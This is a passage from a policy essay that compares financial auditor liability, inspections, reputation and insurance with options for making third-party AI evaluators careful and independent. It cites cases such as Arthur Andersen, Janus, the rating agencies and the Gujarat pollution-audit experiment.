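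Another study found benefits from moving liability towards the client. Some states follow the "audit interference rule", which limits an auditor's right to blame a negligent client when outsiders sue. *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Fox School of Business, 2025) summarises a comparison of states that adopted or rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015. Where states rejected it, clients bore more of the legal risk, paid higher audit fees and were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. An AI developer that expected to pay for accidents might likewise buy more thorough reviews.

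### How much do auditors actually pay?

Auditors have long warned that lawsuits threaten their survival. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) examines how much shareholders recovered from auditors in federal class actions filed between 1996 and June 2016. It identifies 504 suits that named an auditor. Auditors paid something in 77% of the resolved cases filed in 1996–98, but only 38% of those filed in 2011–13.

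Between 2002 and 2015, audit firms' identifiable settlements came to about $1.9 billion, or roughly 1% of the $179 billion or so in audit fees over the same period. The settlement total leaves out legal costs, state lawsuits and settlements whose size was unclear. In 2008, the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body with an interest in limiting liability, estimated that lawsuits cost audit firms about 15% of their revenue, but the two percentages measure different things.

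Part of the decline came from the Supreme Court's decision in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). The Court held that investors can sue someone under the main anti-fraud rule for making a misleading statement only if that person had "ultimate authority" over it. Courts in two federal circuits had previously let investors sue auditors who substantially helped clients prepare false statements. Honigsberg and colleagues compared those circuits with others and found strong evidence that *Janus* reduced what auditors paid. They report that Park's *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* (2017) found no link between narrower liability rules and settlement size. But Park's 554 cases were all filed by 2007, too early to show the effect of *Janus*.

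Audits did not clearly get worse as this liability shrank. The number of companies making large downward corrections to their reported income fell from 124 in 2006 to 37 in 2014. But federal inspectors found insufficient evidence behind 22% of the audits they examined in the first six years of data and 28.5% in the next six. Honigsberg and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this rise because the inspectors do not choose audits at random. Congress had also set up the inspections and tightened other rules in 2002, which could have made up for weaker private lawsuits.

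Even when the average cost of liability is low, an occasional claim can ruin a firm. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American audit firm, went bankrupt in 1990 because of lawsuits. Ernst & Young paid $335 million over its audits of Cendant, the largest settlement that Honigsberg and colleagues identified, and stayed in business. A nonprofit with $20 million could not pay a tenth of that.

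### The lesson of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, more because of a criminal charge than because of private lawsuits. Its staff had shredded documents about Enron, and prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstructing justice. Many clients left before the trial started, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies after it was convicted. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had no audit business left.

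Andersen's end shows that losing clients and licences can hurt an auditor more than paying damages. That threat had not kept Andersen careful, however. It had paid $110 million to settle a shareholder suit over Sunbeam, an earlier accounting scandal, and most of its large clients stayed until Enron failed. The final punishment was severe enough to hurt thousands of employees who had done no work for Enron.

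Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant American audit firms from five to four, which made the authorities wary of destroying another. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade tax, prosecutors agreed to postpone and eventually drop the charge in return for $456 million and other conditions. California would face a similar problem if it wanted to remove a leading AI evaluator from its registry and only two or three others could do the work.

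### Inspections and reputation

Smaller, more frequent penalties may work better. Suppose state inspectors discover one in ten skipped checks, and each discovery costs the evaluator $5 million in lost work, an amount it can afford to lose. The expected cost of skipping a check is then $500,000, more than double the cost of doing it. Inspectors can also penalise a careless review even if no accident follows, whereas a negligence suit requires an injury.

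The result depends on how large the penalty is and how often inspectors look. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that the auditor of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined just $745,000. With the same one-in-ten chance of discovery, a fine of that size would have an expected cost of $74,500, so the evaluator would skip the check. AB 1405 lets California investigate AI auditors but does not require it to.

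Reputation can also encourage care. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show that an auditor afraid of losing future clients will pay for better work even without legal damages. But clients and readers have to notice bad work before they can punish it. DeHaan notes that rating agencies earned record revenue in the mid-2000s while giving inflated ratings to mortgage investments. An AI evaluator's mistakes could stay hidden even longer because the evidence is secret.

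### Will auditors compete to be lenient?

Several governments are planning markets in which AI developers choose among licensed auditors. The FRONTIER Act, the successor to the draft Great American AI Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Connecticut's pilot scheme will allow up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them.

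Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, argues that auditors in such a market would apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and cost. Before 2008, he writes, a bank that could not get an AAA rating from one agency would go to a more compliant one. Buyers often want strict checks, for example when they buy a house that might burn down. But Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would see a lenient auditor as a benefit, because much of the risk falls on other people.

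Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, shares part of this concern. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depended on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Scholl doubts that a licence would prevent this, because the government also certified the rating agencies.

Developers probably shop for leniency more when a favourable verdict gets them more. Some companies used to buy a third credit rating when one of their first two classed their bonds as junk and the other did not. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that they did this less after Dodd-Frank, which also told regulators to stop relying on ratings. Connecticut's scheme, by contrast, makes a certificate more valuable to a defendant.

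Liability could discourage leniency if every auditor faced the same risk. But without minimum assets or insurance, it would favor poorly funded auditors. A firm with $500,000 has little to lose from a careless verdict, so it can charge less and ask fewer questions than a firm with $500 million.

Having a public body assign auditors is a more direct way to make them careful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution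 limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The Gujarat experiment supports the proposals for state assignment and pooled funding in AI, though it tested several changes together and so cannot show which mattered most. A second team can also remeasure a chimney's emissions more easily than it can recheck an AI auditor's verdict of "low risk". Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make AI auditors improve their methods. A regulator could preserve some competition by planting defects in test models and giving more work to the auditors who find more of them.

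If auditors were assigned to developers and paid from pooled fees, a developer could still be slow to answer an auditor's questions. But it could no longer replace the auditor with a friendlier one, so the auditor would find it easier to complain.

### Insuring the developer instead

In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, proposes relying less on auditors that developers choose and requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approves a dangerous model loses its own money, while an auditor that approves one may keep its fee and win the next contract.

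Suppose the developer in the worked example must carry $500 million of insurance, and victims can recover from the developer half the time. The $200,000 check then saves the insurer 0.012 × $500 million × 0.5 = $3 million. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to pay for the check itself and to hire an honest evaluator.

In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI argued that liability automatically grows with the risk and leaves safety decisions to developers, who often know the cheapest way to reduce that risk. This holds only up to the amount a developer can pay, beyond which even a large developer is judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance raises that limit.

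LawAI also argues that insurers can be more careful than their customers. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours too, but its owner has little reason to pay for their safety. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from protecting every house. Similarly, a company that insured several AI developers would benefit from research that made all their models safer.

Insurers may not want to sell AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still never developed good ways to verify customers' security. If the law required AI insurance and nobody would sell it, the government would have to stop developers from operating, provide the insurance itself or waive the rule,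 as the SEC did for Ford.

Other investors could supply some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up cash in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. The cash would be available even if the accident bankrupted the developer. But the disaster must be defined precisely, so victims could go unpaid if the actual one did not quite match the definition.

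Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making leading developers share the cost of one another's catastrophic failures. The developers might then insure each other, as many of the largest American law firms do, and would have a financial reason to monitor their rivals' safety practices. Developers that guard their secrets would probably want an outside evaluator to do the monitoring.

All these arrangements would create paying customers for evaluators, but those customers would use the findings mainly for their own decisions. An insurer that learns a model is dangerous can raise the premium or refuse cover without telling the hospital that is about to buy the model. Unless the law also required the insurer or its evaluator to publish the findings, the hospital would know less than it does now from METR's public reviews.
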